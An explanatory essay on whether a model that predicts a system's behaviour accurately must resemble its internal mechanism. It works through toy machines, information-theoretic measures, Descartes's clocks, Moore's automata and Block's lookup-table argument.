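# Does accurate prediction require a model to resemble the inside of what it predicts?

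## What the question asks

Scientists and engineers often forecast systems whose insides they cannot examine. They use records of a system's past behavior to build a model that assigns accurate probabilities to what it will do next. The question is whether such a model must come to resemble the inside of the system as its forecasts improve. It arises in statistics, cognitive science and the philosophy of science.

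### One lamp, three mechanisms

A lamp repeats the pattern on, on, off forever, with each step lasting one second. Several different mechanisms could drive it. One is a counter that cycles through three states, A, B and C, and lights the lamp in A and B. Another is a counter that cycles through six states, 1 to 6, and lights the lamp in 1, 2, 4 and 5, so it produces the pattern twice per cycle. A third is a motor that pulls a loop of punched tape past an electrical contact. The loop has three positions, hole, hole and blank, and the lamp lights whenever a hole lets the contact close.

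One rule always predicts the next beat correctly, whichever mechanism is at work. If the last two beats were lit, the next will be dark; otherwise it will be lit. Anyone who has watched for two beats can apply this rule.

The lamp's *behaviour* is everything that an outside observer can record. For a system that takes inputs, such as a lamp with a button, behaviour means the outputs it gives for each history of inputs, including histories that nobody has tried. A system's *internals* are the states, steps and parts inside it that produce its behaviour. A *black box* is a system that an observer can study only through its behaviour, as any of the three mechanisms would be in a sealed casing. A *predictor* is any model that takes a system's past behaviour and gives probabilities for what comes next. The two-beat rule is a predictor that gives only probabilities of 0 and 1.

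### Ways of resembling the inside

The two counters plainly have something in common that goes beyond the light they produce. It shows when the states of the larger one merge in pairs:

| Six-state counter | Lamp | Moves to | Three-state counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | on | 2 and 5 | A |
| 2 and 5 | on | 3 and 6 | B |
| 3 and 6 | off | 4 and 1 | C |

Both states in a pair produce the same lamp output and lead to states in the same next pair. A mapping of this kind, from one machine's states to another's, which preserves transitions and outputs but may merge states, is a *homomorphism*. If it merges none, it is an *isomorphism*. Merging states 1 and 2 would not preserve transitions. Both light the lamp, but state 1 leads to another lit beat and state 2 leads to a dark one, so the merged state would not determine whether the next beat is lit. The mapping also does not work in reverse.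 If A, B and C stood for 1, 2 and 3, the step from C back to A would have to stand for a step from 3 to 1, but the six-state counter goes from 3 to 4.

A model and a system have a *state match* when the model's states and transitions map onto the system's in this way, whatever each is made of. Several states on either side may correspond to one state on the other, so a predictor can have a state match with a system and still lack distinctions that exist inside it. The three-state counter, for example, doesn't distinguish the first half of a six-beat cycle from the second. Philosophers of computation use a related idea. Egan (2012) quotes David Chalmers's definition of when a physical system implements a computation, which also relies on grouping physical states into types and pairing those types with formal states.

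The tape loop has a perfect state match with the three-state counter, since its three positions pair off with A, B and C. But the two work differently. The counter stores a number, adds one to it at each beat and starts over when it has passed three, while the tape loop only advances, and a contact closes or stays open. The tape therefore lacks a *step match*, a stronger resemblance in which the model also computes each output by the same sequence of operations as the system. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, quote an example of the same gap from the philosopher Carl Craver. A slide rule, which is two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, will simulate human skill at multiplication, but most people do not multiply that way.

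The strongest kind of match is a *part match*, in which components correspond one to one. Kaplan and Craver, whom Zhao and colleagues also quote, ask for something close to this in neuroscience. On their account, the variables of a successful explanatory model correspond to the components, activities and organisation of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those components. The materials can differ. If the three-state counter is built from relays, a program with one variable for each relay and one rule for each wire would be a part match. Somebody has to decide what counts as a part, and Zhao and colleagues note that an explanation need not go down to the atoms.

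These grades correspond fairly well to levels that cognitive scientists have used for decades. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr held that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and how hardware carries out the algorithm. His example was a cash register, which performs addition, does so by adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and carries out those steps with wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm, so the child and the register could have a step match without a part match.

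Behaviour belongs roughly to Marr's top level, although that level also covers why the task is the right one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, explicitly identifies behaviour with that level. Step match belongs to the middle level and part match mostly to the bottom one. State match falls between the top and middle levels, because a list of states and transitions gives more detail than a list of outputs but doesn't specify how the device gets from one state to the next. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice available at each. If he was right, knowing what a device does will usually leave several possibilities for how it does it.

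### What it means to predict well

*Accuracy* is how well a predictor's probabilities match what happens. The usual measure is log loss: take the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that actually occurred, and take minus its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2 the result comes in bits. A forecast of 0.5 costs 1 bit whatever happens. A forecast of 0.9 that comes true costs about 0.15 bits. If it fails, the outcome that did occur had a probability of only 0.1, and the cost is about 3.3 bits. Over a sequence of $N$ outputs the costs add up:

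$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{P(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output at beat $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the same sum as the standard training objective for language models, which predict a text one fragment at a time. The word "bits" is literal because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, the loss on an outcome equals the length of the code needed to record it when the code is built from the predictor's probabilities, so better predictions give a shorter record.

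Low loss is not quite the same thing as good prediction, however. Nobody can get below an average of 1 bit per toss on a fair coin. In general the average loss is lowest when the predictor's probabilities equal the true ones, and what remains then is the system's own randomness. A predictor is as accurate as it can be when it reaches that floor, wherever the floor lies. For the lamp it lies at zero, and three simple predictors approach it as follows:

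| What the predictor uses | Situations it tells apart | Average loss per beat |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that two beats in three are lit | 1 | 0.92 bits |
| The last beat | 2 | 0.67 bits |
| The last two beats | 3 | 0 bits |

The middle predictor forecasts light with certainty after a dark beat and gives even odds after a lit one. A sequence generated from it, with each beat drawn at random according to those odds, would in the long run contain the right share of lit beats and of each kind of neighbouring pair. It would also contain runs of four or five lit beats, which the lamp never produces. So a model can match some of a system's statistics without being able to predict its exact sequence.

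The difference shows up outside toy cases. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an older language model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. The statistics of the training text affected GPT-4's answers even though a number's frequency is no help in counting.

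So far the observer has only watched. An *intervention* is a change that somebody makes to a system from outside, and it can matter a great deal whether a forecast has to survive one. Zhao and colleagues use the barometer to make the point: its reading helps to predict the weather, but the instrument does not produce the weather, and nobody could bring on a storm by pushing the needle. With the lamp, suppose a technician opens the casing and rewires a single dark state so that it lights the lamp. In the three-state counter that state is C, and the lamp now shines without a break. In the six-state counter the technician can change state 6 and leave state 3 alone, and the lamp then goes dark on one beat in six. Hours of watching could not have told the two counters apart, and one soldered wire does. (The tape, with a hole punched in its blank position, behaves like the three-state counter,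 as one would expect from the perfect state match between them.)

Pressing a button on the outside of the casing would also be an intervention, but it leaves the box closed. A predictor based only on passive observation may have no data on the responses to a button press, even though they are part of the system's behaviour.

### The claim in dispute

The disputed claim is that the more accurately a predictor forecasts a system's behaviour, the more of that system's internals it must contain. In the blog post *prediction and capacity to represent*, sbenthall (2014) states a version of this claim, that an agent is predictable only to the extent that it has a knowable internal structure, and only if the predictor can represent that structure.

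The claim is neither true nor false until "resemble" and "accurate" have definite meanings. If resemblance means a part match, the lamp is a counterexample, because the two-beat rule predicts it perfectly and contains neither tape nor motor. If resemblance means a state match that allows mergers, the lamp supports the claim, because a predictor with zero loss has to distinguish three situations, which correspond to A, B and C.

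"Accurate" is just as ambiguous. A predictor may be accurate about a system's long-run frequencies or about its next output, and either when the system is left alone or when someone keeps disturbing it. Accuracy also depends on how much the observer records. If the record includes the hum of the tape motor, the three boxes no longer behave alike. Marr used this more detailed kind of evidence when he and Tomaso Poggio rejected their first algorithm for stereo vision as an account of the brain. He observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and experiments on human perception showed that the brain was not using that one.

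Three positions are on offer. One is sbenthall's, that accuracy forces resemblance, and its defenders often have a rich kind of resemblance in mind.

The opposing position is that accurate prediction does not require a model to resemble the inside of what it predicts. The objection in the first reply under *prediction and capacity to represent* was that one can know birds will migrate at certain times of the year "while knowing nothing about their insides".

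The intermediate position is that accuracy requires only a state match. A good predictor must keep track of whatever differences in the past bear on the future, but it can do so by any steps and with any parts. Nayebi (2026) proves a result of this general type in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. If an agent's average score falls only slightly short of the best possible across suitable families of tasks about predicting what follows from actions, its internal state must have predictive structure.

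## The case that better prediction needs a closer copy

In *prediction and capacity to represent*, Sebastian Benthall adds that a predictor must have collected data the agent gives off, as well as being able to represent the agent's internal structure. On this view, people surprise each other because nobody can represent another person's internal structure very well, and worms are easier to predict because existing computers can model theirs.

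Most of the replies described things that people can predict without knowing the mechanism. The first commenter brought up migrating birds, and Benthall asked whether something outside the birds makes them migrate. Presumably nothing does, but a birdwatcher with a calendar can predict the date correctly either way. Another commenter could predict almost everything a car would do without being able to build an engine or name most of its parts. That commenter knew which inputs led to which outputs (pressing the pedal makes the engine go, and skipping oil changes makes things break), but conceded that cars may be an unfair example because engineers design them for laypeople.

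Richard Kennaway defended Benthall, writing that anyone who interacts with a system needs a causal model of it. He found it hard to see how such a model could fail to be a model, accurate or not, of the system's insides. (Under Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, anything that controls a system must meet a similar requirement.) But the driver's list of pedals and responses seems to be a causal model that covers only behaviour.

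Benthall accepted a different reply, from a commenter called Dagon, who suggested asking how big a model must be to predict correctly. A human being may be the smallest perfect model of itself, or its internals may contain redundancy and inefficiency, in which case a smaller model could reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Benthall wrote that this seemed correct. That is a significant concession, because if such a smaller model exists, perfect prediction does not require the model's parts to match the person's.

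Others have made the claim more strongly. Scott Aaronson has claimed that a perfect predictor of you would be a copy of you. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it (a token is a fragment of text). People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, and Sutskever held that a language model could deduce all of these from the prediction task.

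Four arguments could support claims of this kind. Each has some merit but depends on an extra assumption that its defenders often leave out.

### Traces

The argument from traces is the closest to Sutskever's:

- Premise 1: A crude model of a system makes errors that a better model would avoid.
- Premise 2: Internals that the crude model leaves out cause those errors.
- Conclusion: Anyone who wants to remove the errors must put the missing internals into the model.

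One can work out exactly how much a missing internal fact is worth. Let $X_i$ be the next output, $X_{<i}$ the past behaviour, and $M$ an internal fact that the observer doesn't know, such as a counter's current state. Compare two forecasters who both make the best possible use of the past, one of whom also knows $M$. The second forecaster's expected log loss is lower by an amount called the conditional mutual information:

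$$I(X_i;M\mid X_{<i})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(X_i\mid X_{<i},M)}{P(X_i\mid X_{<i})}\right]$$

To compute this quantity, we divide the probability that the informed forecaster gave to the output that occurred by the probability that the other forecaster gave it, take the logarithm, and average over everything that could happen. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when learning $M$ would not change the forecast of someone who already knows the past.

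Suppose $M$ is whether the six-state counter from the previous section is in states 1 to 3 or in states 4 to 6. The last two beats determine the next one, so both forecasters give it a probability of 1. The ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0. Representing the two halves of the cycle does not improve the forecast, even though they are real states of the machine.

Suppose a box tosses a fair coin every second, stores the result $M$, and shows it on the lamp one second later. Given only the past, each outcome has a probability of ½. Knowing $M$ doubles the probability of the correct outcome to 1, so $M$ is worth 1 bit, which is the entire loss. But an outside observer can't learn $M$ before the lamp shows it. Building a second box to the same plan wouldn't help. It would be a part match for the first, but its coin would fall independently, so the two lamps would agree only half the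 time.

The formula limits the gain only for a forecaster that already uses the past as well as possible. The predictor that used only the last beat of the lamp lost 0.67 bits per beat. Adding the counter's state would bring that loss down to zero, but so would one more beat of memory, which requires no model of the counter. The improvement therefore doesn't by itself support the traces argument. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review of learning from people's corrections, separates the two sources of improvement. A learner's gain equals the mutual information minus any increase in its own avoidable loss. A crude learner can therefore gain more than the formula allows by correcting faults unrelated to $M$, or get worse after receiving $M$ if its avoidable loss rises by more than the mutual information.

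If $M$ never changes, as with a machine's wiring, there is also a ceiling on the total gain over a whole record:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(X_i;M\mid X_{<i})=I(X_1,\ldots,X_N;M)\le H(M)$$

Here $H(M)$ is the average number of bits needed to state $M$. Suppose a coin toss sets a hidden switch once, and the switch then keeps a lamp either always on or always off. Knowing the switch's setting provides 1 bit of information about the lamp before the first beat and none afterwards, because the first beat reveals the setting.

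*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason for using log loss here. It starts from the modest requirement that processing the data about an outcome should never increase the measured benefit of a clue to it. When the outcome has at least three possible values, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, apart from a change of units. When the outcome has only two, as with a lamp, other measures meet it too.

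Knowing an internal fact that changes the probabilities may not improve a forecast's score under a cruder scoring method. If the fact moves the chance of light from 80% to either 90% or 70%, equally often, knowing it cuts log loss by about 0.05 bits. It doesn't increase the number of correct guesses, because "lit" is the best guess in either case. A fact that changes none of the probabilities cannot improve a forecast under any scoring method.

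So modelling a system's internals can improve accuracy only where those internals affect the output and past outputs don't already supply the same information. The argument for a closer copy would need every internal difference to affect behaviour eventually, and no summary of past outputs to supply the same information. In Sutskever's example, the question is how much a writer's psychology affects the text. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post on predictive training, gives reasons to doubt that the text reveals much. Internet text has many authors and all kinds of noise, and it is consistent with a very large number of hypotheses about how it was produced. Perfect inference would weight those hypotheses correctly but might still be unable to settle on one.

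### Elimination

Defenders of the claim can reply that more demanding tests will thin the hypotheses out:

- Premise 1: Each harder test removes candidate models that passed the easier ones.
- Premise 2: As the candidates become fewer, those that remain become more alike.
- Premise 3: The real system passes all the tests, so it is one of those that remain.
- Conclusion: A model that passes hard enough tests resembles the real system.

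Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call the idea behind the first two premises the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of solutions. They count one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. Far fewer networks can sort real photographs into a thousand categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Primates are good at recognising objects in natural scenes, so a network that can sort the photographs is more likely to work as a primate's visual system does.

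Evidence for this view comes from deep networks that computer scientists trained to categorise photographs, without any data from brains. After a linear fit between the networks' units and recorded neurons, the hidden layers predicted the activity of neurons in monkey visual cortex better than any earlier model. Middle layers matched middle areas of the cortex, and late layers matched late ones. Untrained networks did worse, as did shallower networks and layers paired with the wrong brain area. These results would be very hard to explain if accuracy at a task had no bearing on a network's internals.

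Cao and Yamins call their principle a tautology, and it is one about the size of the set, but the systems in a small set can still differ from each other. No test of the lamp's light, however hard, will rule out the tape loop and leave the three-state counter, because systems with the same behaviour pass and fail together. Cao and Yamins allow for this by claiming similarity only in functionally relevant respects, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They also accept that the approach will fail for a brain structure that owes its form to historical accident or to limits on how an embryo develops. Their standard of resemblance is therefore loose. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), they relax Kaplan and Craver's requirement so that a model's internal structure need not be identical to the target's.

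Five years later Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the principle into theorems. They compare two layered networks that do the same task. The networks match weakly at a layer if a linear map plus a shift turns one network's activity there into the other's. They match strongly if individual units pair off, apart from rescaling. Let $d$ be the number of units in a layer, and let $m$ be the smallest number of working units with which any network of that design can do the task to the required accuracy. If the two networks match weakly at this layer and the next, then

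$$\text{share of units that pair off}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task cannot be done with fewer than 80, at least 80 of them have a partner in the other network. A further theorem shows that when both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, a weak match at the final layer implies weak matches at the layers before it, except for a vanishingly rare set of networks.

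This is close to a part match derived from performance, and it is the best result supporting the elimination argument. The theorems require that both systems be layered networks with similar kinds of units, that both be minimal, and that the task need most of the units. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to find out whether brains and trained networks meet these conditions. They also cite an experiment in which harder tasks made the dynamics of trained recurrent networks more alike but their connection weights less alike.

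Comparisons of large models provide similar evidence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues propose that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the convergence weakens under stricter criteria for agreement. Gröger and colleagues challenge the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their result to mean that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. Even real agreement between two predictors would not show that either resembles the system they predict, because they could share only a summary of its outputs.

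The argument therefore depends on what the tests cover. Nayebi points out that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. According to *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), models can converge on a representation aligned with reality as long as their tasks together span the space that underlies the data. Collecting more data of the same kind may not widen the coverage. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades. More such records will not show whether less work helps or whether able students finish sooner. Finding out requires background knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of an intervention.

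A further problem is that flexible models can pass a test without narrowing down the mechanism. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the oscillator that drives cell division in frog embryos. The detailed model has 13 adjustable numbers. The simple one has 3, because it replaces a network of reactions with a response curve that experimenters have measured. Both reproduce a cycle of about 40 minutes. Gelens and colleagues then varied the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a key protein, and checked which pairs of rates could produce the right period. About 85% of pairs could in the detailed model, because its other 11 numbers could usually be adjusted to compensate, compared with about 2% in the simple model.

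This comparison may be unfair, because a single period is an easy test and the simple model had extra data. Gelens and colleagues reply that the detailed model could not make good use of those data, because its response curve depends on all 11 internal numbers at once and many combinations would fit. They accept that such models often forecast reliably. But the forecasts are reliable because they change little when most of the internal numbers change, so we can learn little about those numbers from a good forecast. The simple model reproduces the cycle just as well and includes less of the cell's machinery.

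The elimination argument therefore works only if the tests probe every internal difference in question and the candidates come from a family of models in which other parts can do little to compensate for those differences.

### Economy

A preference for short descriptions might supply that second assumption, since it penalises surplus machinery:

- Premise 1: The more accurately a model predicts, the shorter the record it allows.
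- Premise 2: The shortest program that reproduces a long output tends to be the process that made it.
- Conclusion: As a model improves, it approaches the process that made the output.

The first premise follows from the link between log loss and code length. The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, adds the cost of stating the model. It recommends the model that minimises

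$$L(\text{model})+L(\text{data}\mid\text{model})$$

where both lengths are in bits and the second is the model's total log loss on the data. For a million beats of the lamp, the predictor that looks only at the last beat needs about 670,000 bits plus a short statement of its rule. The two-beat rule needs almost nothing beyond its own statement.

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more general scheme in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* takes every program whose output begins with the observed record, gives a program of length $|p|$ bits the weight $2^{-|p|}$, and combines the programs' forecasts by weighted vote. A program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

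Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applies the same idea to language models. Early in training, a network can do well by memorising sums, because a table of examples is easier to learn than a method. But a table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, and each extra digit multiplies that by 100, while a method for adding stays the same length. Gwern concludes that "the simplest 'arithmetic' model which accurately predicts the data just is arithmetic".

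That seems right about what the model computes, but there are many ways to add. People did some of the sums on the internet in their heads, some on paper and some with calculators, so a network that adds correctly cannot match all of these methods step by step.

The second premise has a more basic fault, which Dagon anticipated in a comment. If the box contains the six-state counter, the three-state counter still gives the same output with fewer states, and in most languages its program will be shorter. Both counters then describe the lamp perfectly, but applying the principle leads to the wrong one, and observing more beats will never correct the error.

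The qualifier "in most languages" also matters, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same record differ by no more than a constant, which is roughly the length of a translator between the languages. That constant hardly matters to the total length when the record is very long, but when two programs predict equally well and differ by only a few dozen bits, it can easily affect which is shorter. Choosing between rival mechanisms involves this kind of close comparison.

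Finding the shortest program is a separate difficulty. Its length, the Kolmogorov complexity of the record, is uncomputable, as Yamins and Nayebi mention when they explain why they chose a different measure. No procedure can find the shortest program for every record, so a real learner has to settle for whatever short program its search finds. *larger language models may disappoint you* makes a related complaint about Gwern's reasoning, that a result about perfect prediction in the limit does not show when a model somebody can build will come close.

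To rescue the argument, we would have to assume that the system is about as simple as anything with its behaviour could be, in a language that the learner shares and can search. This assumption has some appeal in physics, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* openly invokes it, suggesting that the shared representation may be simple if scientists are right that the fundamental laws are simple. The assumption looks doubtful for living things. Cao and Yamins see no good reason to expect a short formula for the parameters of a biological system, because repeated optimisation tends to produce complicated forms.

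### Success

The last argument needs no theory of program length. It starts from a model that already works:

- Premise 1: The model makes accurate predictions on a difficult problem.
- Premise 2: If the model had the mechanism wrong, such accuracy would be an extraordinary coincidence.
- Conclusion: The model probably has the mechanism right, at least roughly.

Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam used in 1975 to defend the view that successful science is approximately true. Cao and Yamins apply it to the networks that predicted neural activity. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ronald Giere, in which James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA predicts a particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph. Chemists knew enough about X-rays to judge that the right structure would very probably produce that pattern, and that a very different structure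 probably wouldn't. The argument depends on the second judgement.

How strongly good predictions support a mechanism also depends on how many wrong candidates there are. Suppose that 1 mechanism in 1,000 is right and always predicts well, while each wrong one has a 1% chance of predicting well. About 10 wrong mechanisms will then predict well for every right one, so a mechanism that predicts well has only a 9% chance of being right, up from 0.1% before the test.

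Kennaway and ChristianKl, two commenters under Benthall's post, argued over cases where a company develops a drug to act on a chosen biological pathway. Clinical trials show that the drug helps patients, but it might do so by acting on something else. Kennaway called this a wrong model that happened to make a right prediction, and a poor basis for saying that nobody needs to model mechanisms. ChristianKl replied that with failure rates above 90%, getting any drug through trials is a matter of luck. If so, a success is weak evidence for the theory behind the drug.

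Ptolemy's model of the planets is the most famous counterexample. Around AD 150, he described each planet as moving on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels around a larger circle centred near the Earth. The model reproduces the way planets appear to stop, go backwards for a few weeks or months and then move forward again. Although no planet moves on such a path, the model predicted their positions well enough for astronomers to use it for about fourteen centuries.

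Ptolemy's model fit well partly because it was flexible. With enough circles on circles, one can approximate almost any repeating path, so a good fit alone is not much of an achievement. But Ptolemy used only a few, and his success wasn't luck, because for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn the epicycle reproduces the effect of the Earth's yearly motion round the Sun. He had the changing directions between the bodies approximately right, as any good predictor of planetary positions must, even though he had the wrong bodies moving. Premise 2 fails here because it allows only for the right mechanism or a coincidence, and Ptolemy had a wrong mechanism that preserved the relations on which the predictions depend.

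The argument works if we assume that any model that predicted equally well would have to share the same mechanism. Watson and Crick's colleagues had some grounds for assuming this, because they knew what X-ray patterns various other molecular structures produce. Ptolemy's readers did not, because they could observe only the directions of the planets in the sky, which would have been the same if the Earth moved.

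## Clocks that agree on the time and differ inside

Two clocks can show the same time but have different mechanisms inside. René Descartes used this example to describe the difficulty of explaining particles too small to see, a limit similar to that of Ptolemy's readers, who could observe only directions in the sky. It has become the standard example against the claim that a good predictor must resemble what it predicts.

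### Two clocks and a closed watch

Descartes, in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), tried to explain the whole material world by the shapes, sizes and motions of tiny particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics*, he wanted these explanations to replace the "substantial forms" of medieval philosophy, inner essences that supposedly gave bodies their powers. He explained magnetism, for example, by grooved particles that streamed through matching passages in iron.

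Descartes said he worked out the shapes of things nobody can perceive by reasoning like someone experienced with machinery, who sees some parts of a machine and guesses the rest. In Part IV, article 204 of the *Principles of Philosophy*, he conceded that this proves little. A craftsman could make two equally reliable clocks that look the same from outside but have completely different mechanisms, and God could likewise have produced everything we see in many different ways. Descartes concluded that a hypothesis about hidden causes is good enough if it agrees with all the phenomena. He thought medicine and engineering need nothing more, because they deal only with things we can perceive.

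In the next two articles Descartes took much of this back. He imagined someone reading a coded Latin document by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and finding that the result makes sense. The reader could still be wrong about the code, but that is hard to believe if the document is long. Descartes thought his principles fitted so many facts about magnetism, fire and the rest of the world that they too could hardly be false. He even held that there was almost no other intelligible way to explain the general features of the universe.

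This is an early form of the no-miracles argument, and it led him to a false conclusion, since magnets contain no grooved particles. The argument is much stronger for the code than for his physics, because a wrong key has thousands of chances to produce nonsense in a long text, whereas Descartes could adjust his particles to suit each known property of the magnet. But even the right key tells the reader only which letter stands for which, not whether the writer looked them up in a printed table or turned a pair of lettered discs.

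Descartes's clocks can be opened to see how they work. In *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), Einstein and Infeld compared the physicist to a man who sees the face and moving hands of a watch and hears it tick, but can never open the case. He may think of a mechanism that explains everything he observes, but he can't be sure it is the only one that would. He cannot even imagine what it would mean to compare his picture with the real mechanism. Einstein and Infeld had just made the same point about planetary theory, where mechanics works very well but a system with different assumptions might work just as well.

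They still expected progress. The man believes that as he learns more, his picture will become simpler and explain a wider range of observations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a better predictor must contain more of the mechanism, because the improved picture may have fewer parts than the old one. The ticking does give the man some evidence about the inside, however. Many older wristwatches tick five times a second, while a tall clock with a one-metre pendulum ticks once a second, so counting ticks lets him rule out mechanisms that he couldn't rule out by watching the hands alone.

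### A table with no works

A 12-hour dial read to the minute has 12 × 60 = 720 possible readings. A table can list each reading beside the one that follows it, such as 3:40 beside 3:41 and 11:59 beside 12:00. As long as the clock runs properly, this table predicts every reading from the one before, with a log loss of zero. The table contains no spring, wheel or pendulum, and it works equally well for a clock that runs on a falling weight and one that runs on a battery.

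Like the two-beat rule for the lamp, the table predicts perfectly without a part match. It has no step match either, because a pendulum clock counts swings and gears them down, whereas a person using the table finds a row and reads across. It does have a coarse state match, because every working clock passes through some condition in which its dial shows 3:40. But in a clock with a one-second beat, the single row for 3:40 groups together sixty beats of the pendulum and everything the wheels do during that minute.

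The mathematician Edward Moore proved a much more general result in 1956. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states, and experiments of the kind *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes, in which the experimenter feeds in a finite sequence of inputs, records the outputs and tries to infer what is inside. Moore showed that for any machine and any such experiment, some other machine would have given the same results.

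The lamp that repeats on, on, off shows why. Suppose someone watches it for a million beats. A machine with a million and one states could match those beats and then stay dark forever. The next beat would reveal the difference, because the real lamp would be lit, but another machine could match that beat too before going dark. No finite record rules out every machine of this kind.

These imitations must have many states, though, which gives defenders of the claim a partial answer. If two machines take no inputs and have at most $n$ states each, and their first $2n-1$ outputs agree, then all their later outputs agree too. This follows from Moore's methods. An observer who somehow knew that the lamp had at most six states could therefore watch 11 beats and predict every later one.

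But that observer would still not know what was inside. Imagine a nine-state counter that goes through the lamp's pattern three times per cycle, and compare it with the six-state counter that goes through it twice. Their lights agree forever, but no homomorphism runs from either machine to the other. After six beats the six-state counter is back where it started, so its counterpart would have to be back at its own starting point, and the nine-state counter is still three beats short. In the other direction, nine beats bring the nine-state counter home and leave the six-state one halfway round. Calude and colleagues give a similar pair of machines with ten states each. Their behaviour is the same, but neither can imitate the other's transitions. (Each of the two lamp counters does map onto the three-state counter, so they have that much structure in common.)

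Even a complete diagram of a machine may not let an experimenter discover its starting state. Moore described machines in which an input that separates some of the possible starting states can send others into the same state, after which no test can distinguish them. Calude and colleagues note that physicists have used this as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

### A table that holds a conversation

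The philosopher Ned Block applied the same idea to minds in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines a machine that takes an hour-long Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

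When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge answers, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Whatever the judge types, the reply is sensible. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

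The question of prediction doesn't depend on that verdict. Block admits that the machine he describes converses sensibly but doesn't duplicate a real person. But the programmers could use a good psychological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say at every point. The resulting table would predict her replies without reproducing any of her thoughts.

The obvious objection is that a conversation would need too many entries. The dial needs only 720 because the clock takes no input, but each remark in a conversation multiplies the number of possible continuations. Block discusses an estimate based on George Miller's figure of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense and an hour's test needs 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

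Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a table of any given size would last. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, and each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes roughly 16.7 bits a second. Each additional bit doubles the number of conversations to store. A memory of $S$ bits can therefore cover a conversation of about

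$$t=\frac{\log_2 S}{16.7}\ \text{seconds}$$

Shieber first considers a machine whose memory fills the universe, with one bit in every cube one Planck length wide, about $10^{-35}$ metres. This memory holds about $5\times10^{183}$ bits, enough for 37 seconds of conversation. Increasing its radius tenfold adds little more than half a second. A memory one mile in radius, with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, is enough for less than 6 seconds. Shieber concludes that the argument from memorising machines fails as an objection to the Turing Test.

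Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That seems fair for a question about definitions, but Shieber's numbers still matter for understanding real predictors. A physical system that can predict a person through an hour of open conversation must be exploiting regularities, because the numbers rule out looking up the whole conversation in a table.

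No theorem lists what a compact program with the same abilities must contain. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a common argument that such a program would have to include representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning, and the other parts of a mind, because it could not otherwise be so small. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but does not endorse its conclusion about which programs are sentient.

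A list of general abilities would not identify a single mechanism either. One of Block's examples shows this better than his table does. One machine draws inferences directly from English sentences, using complicated rules. Another first translates the sentences into a logical notation, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Both machines could give the same answers, and both could be compact, so the size objection that rules out the table does not apply to them.

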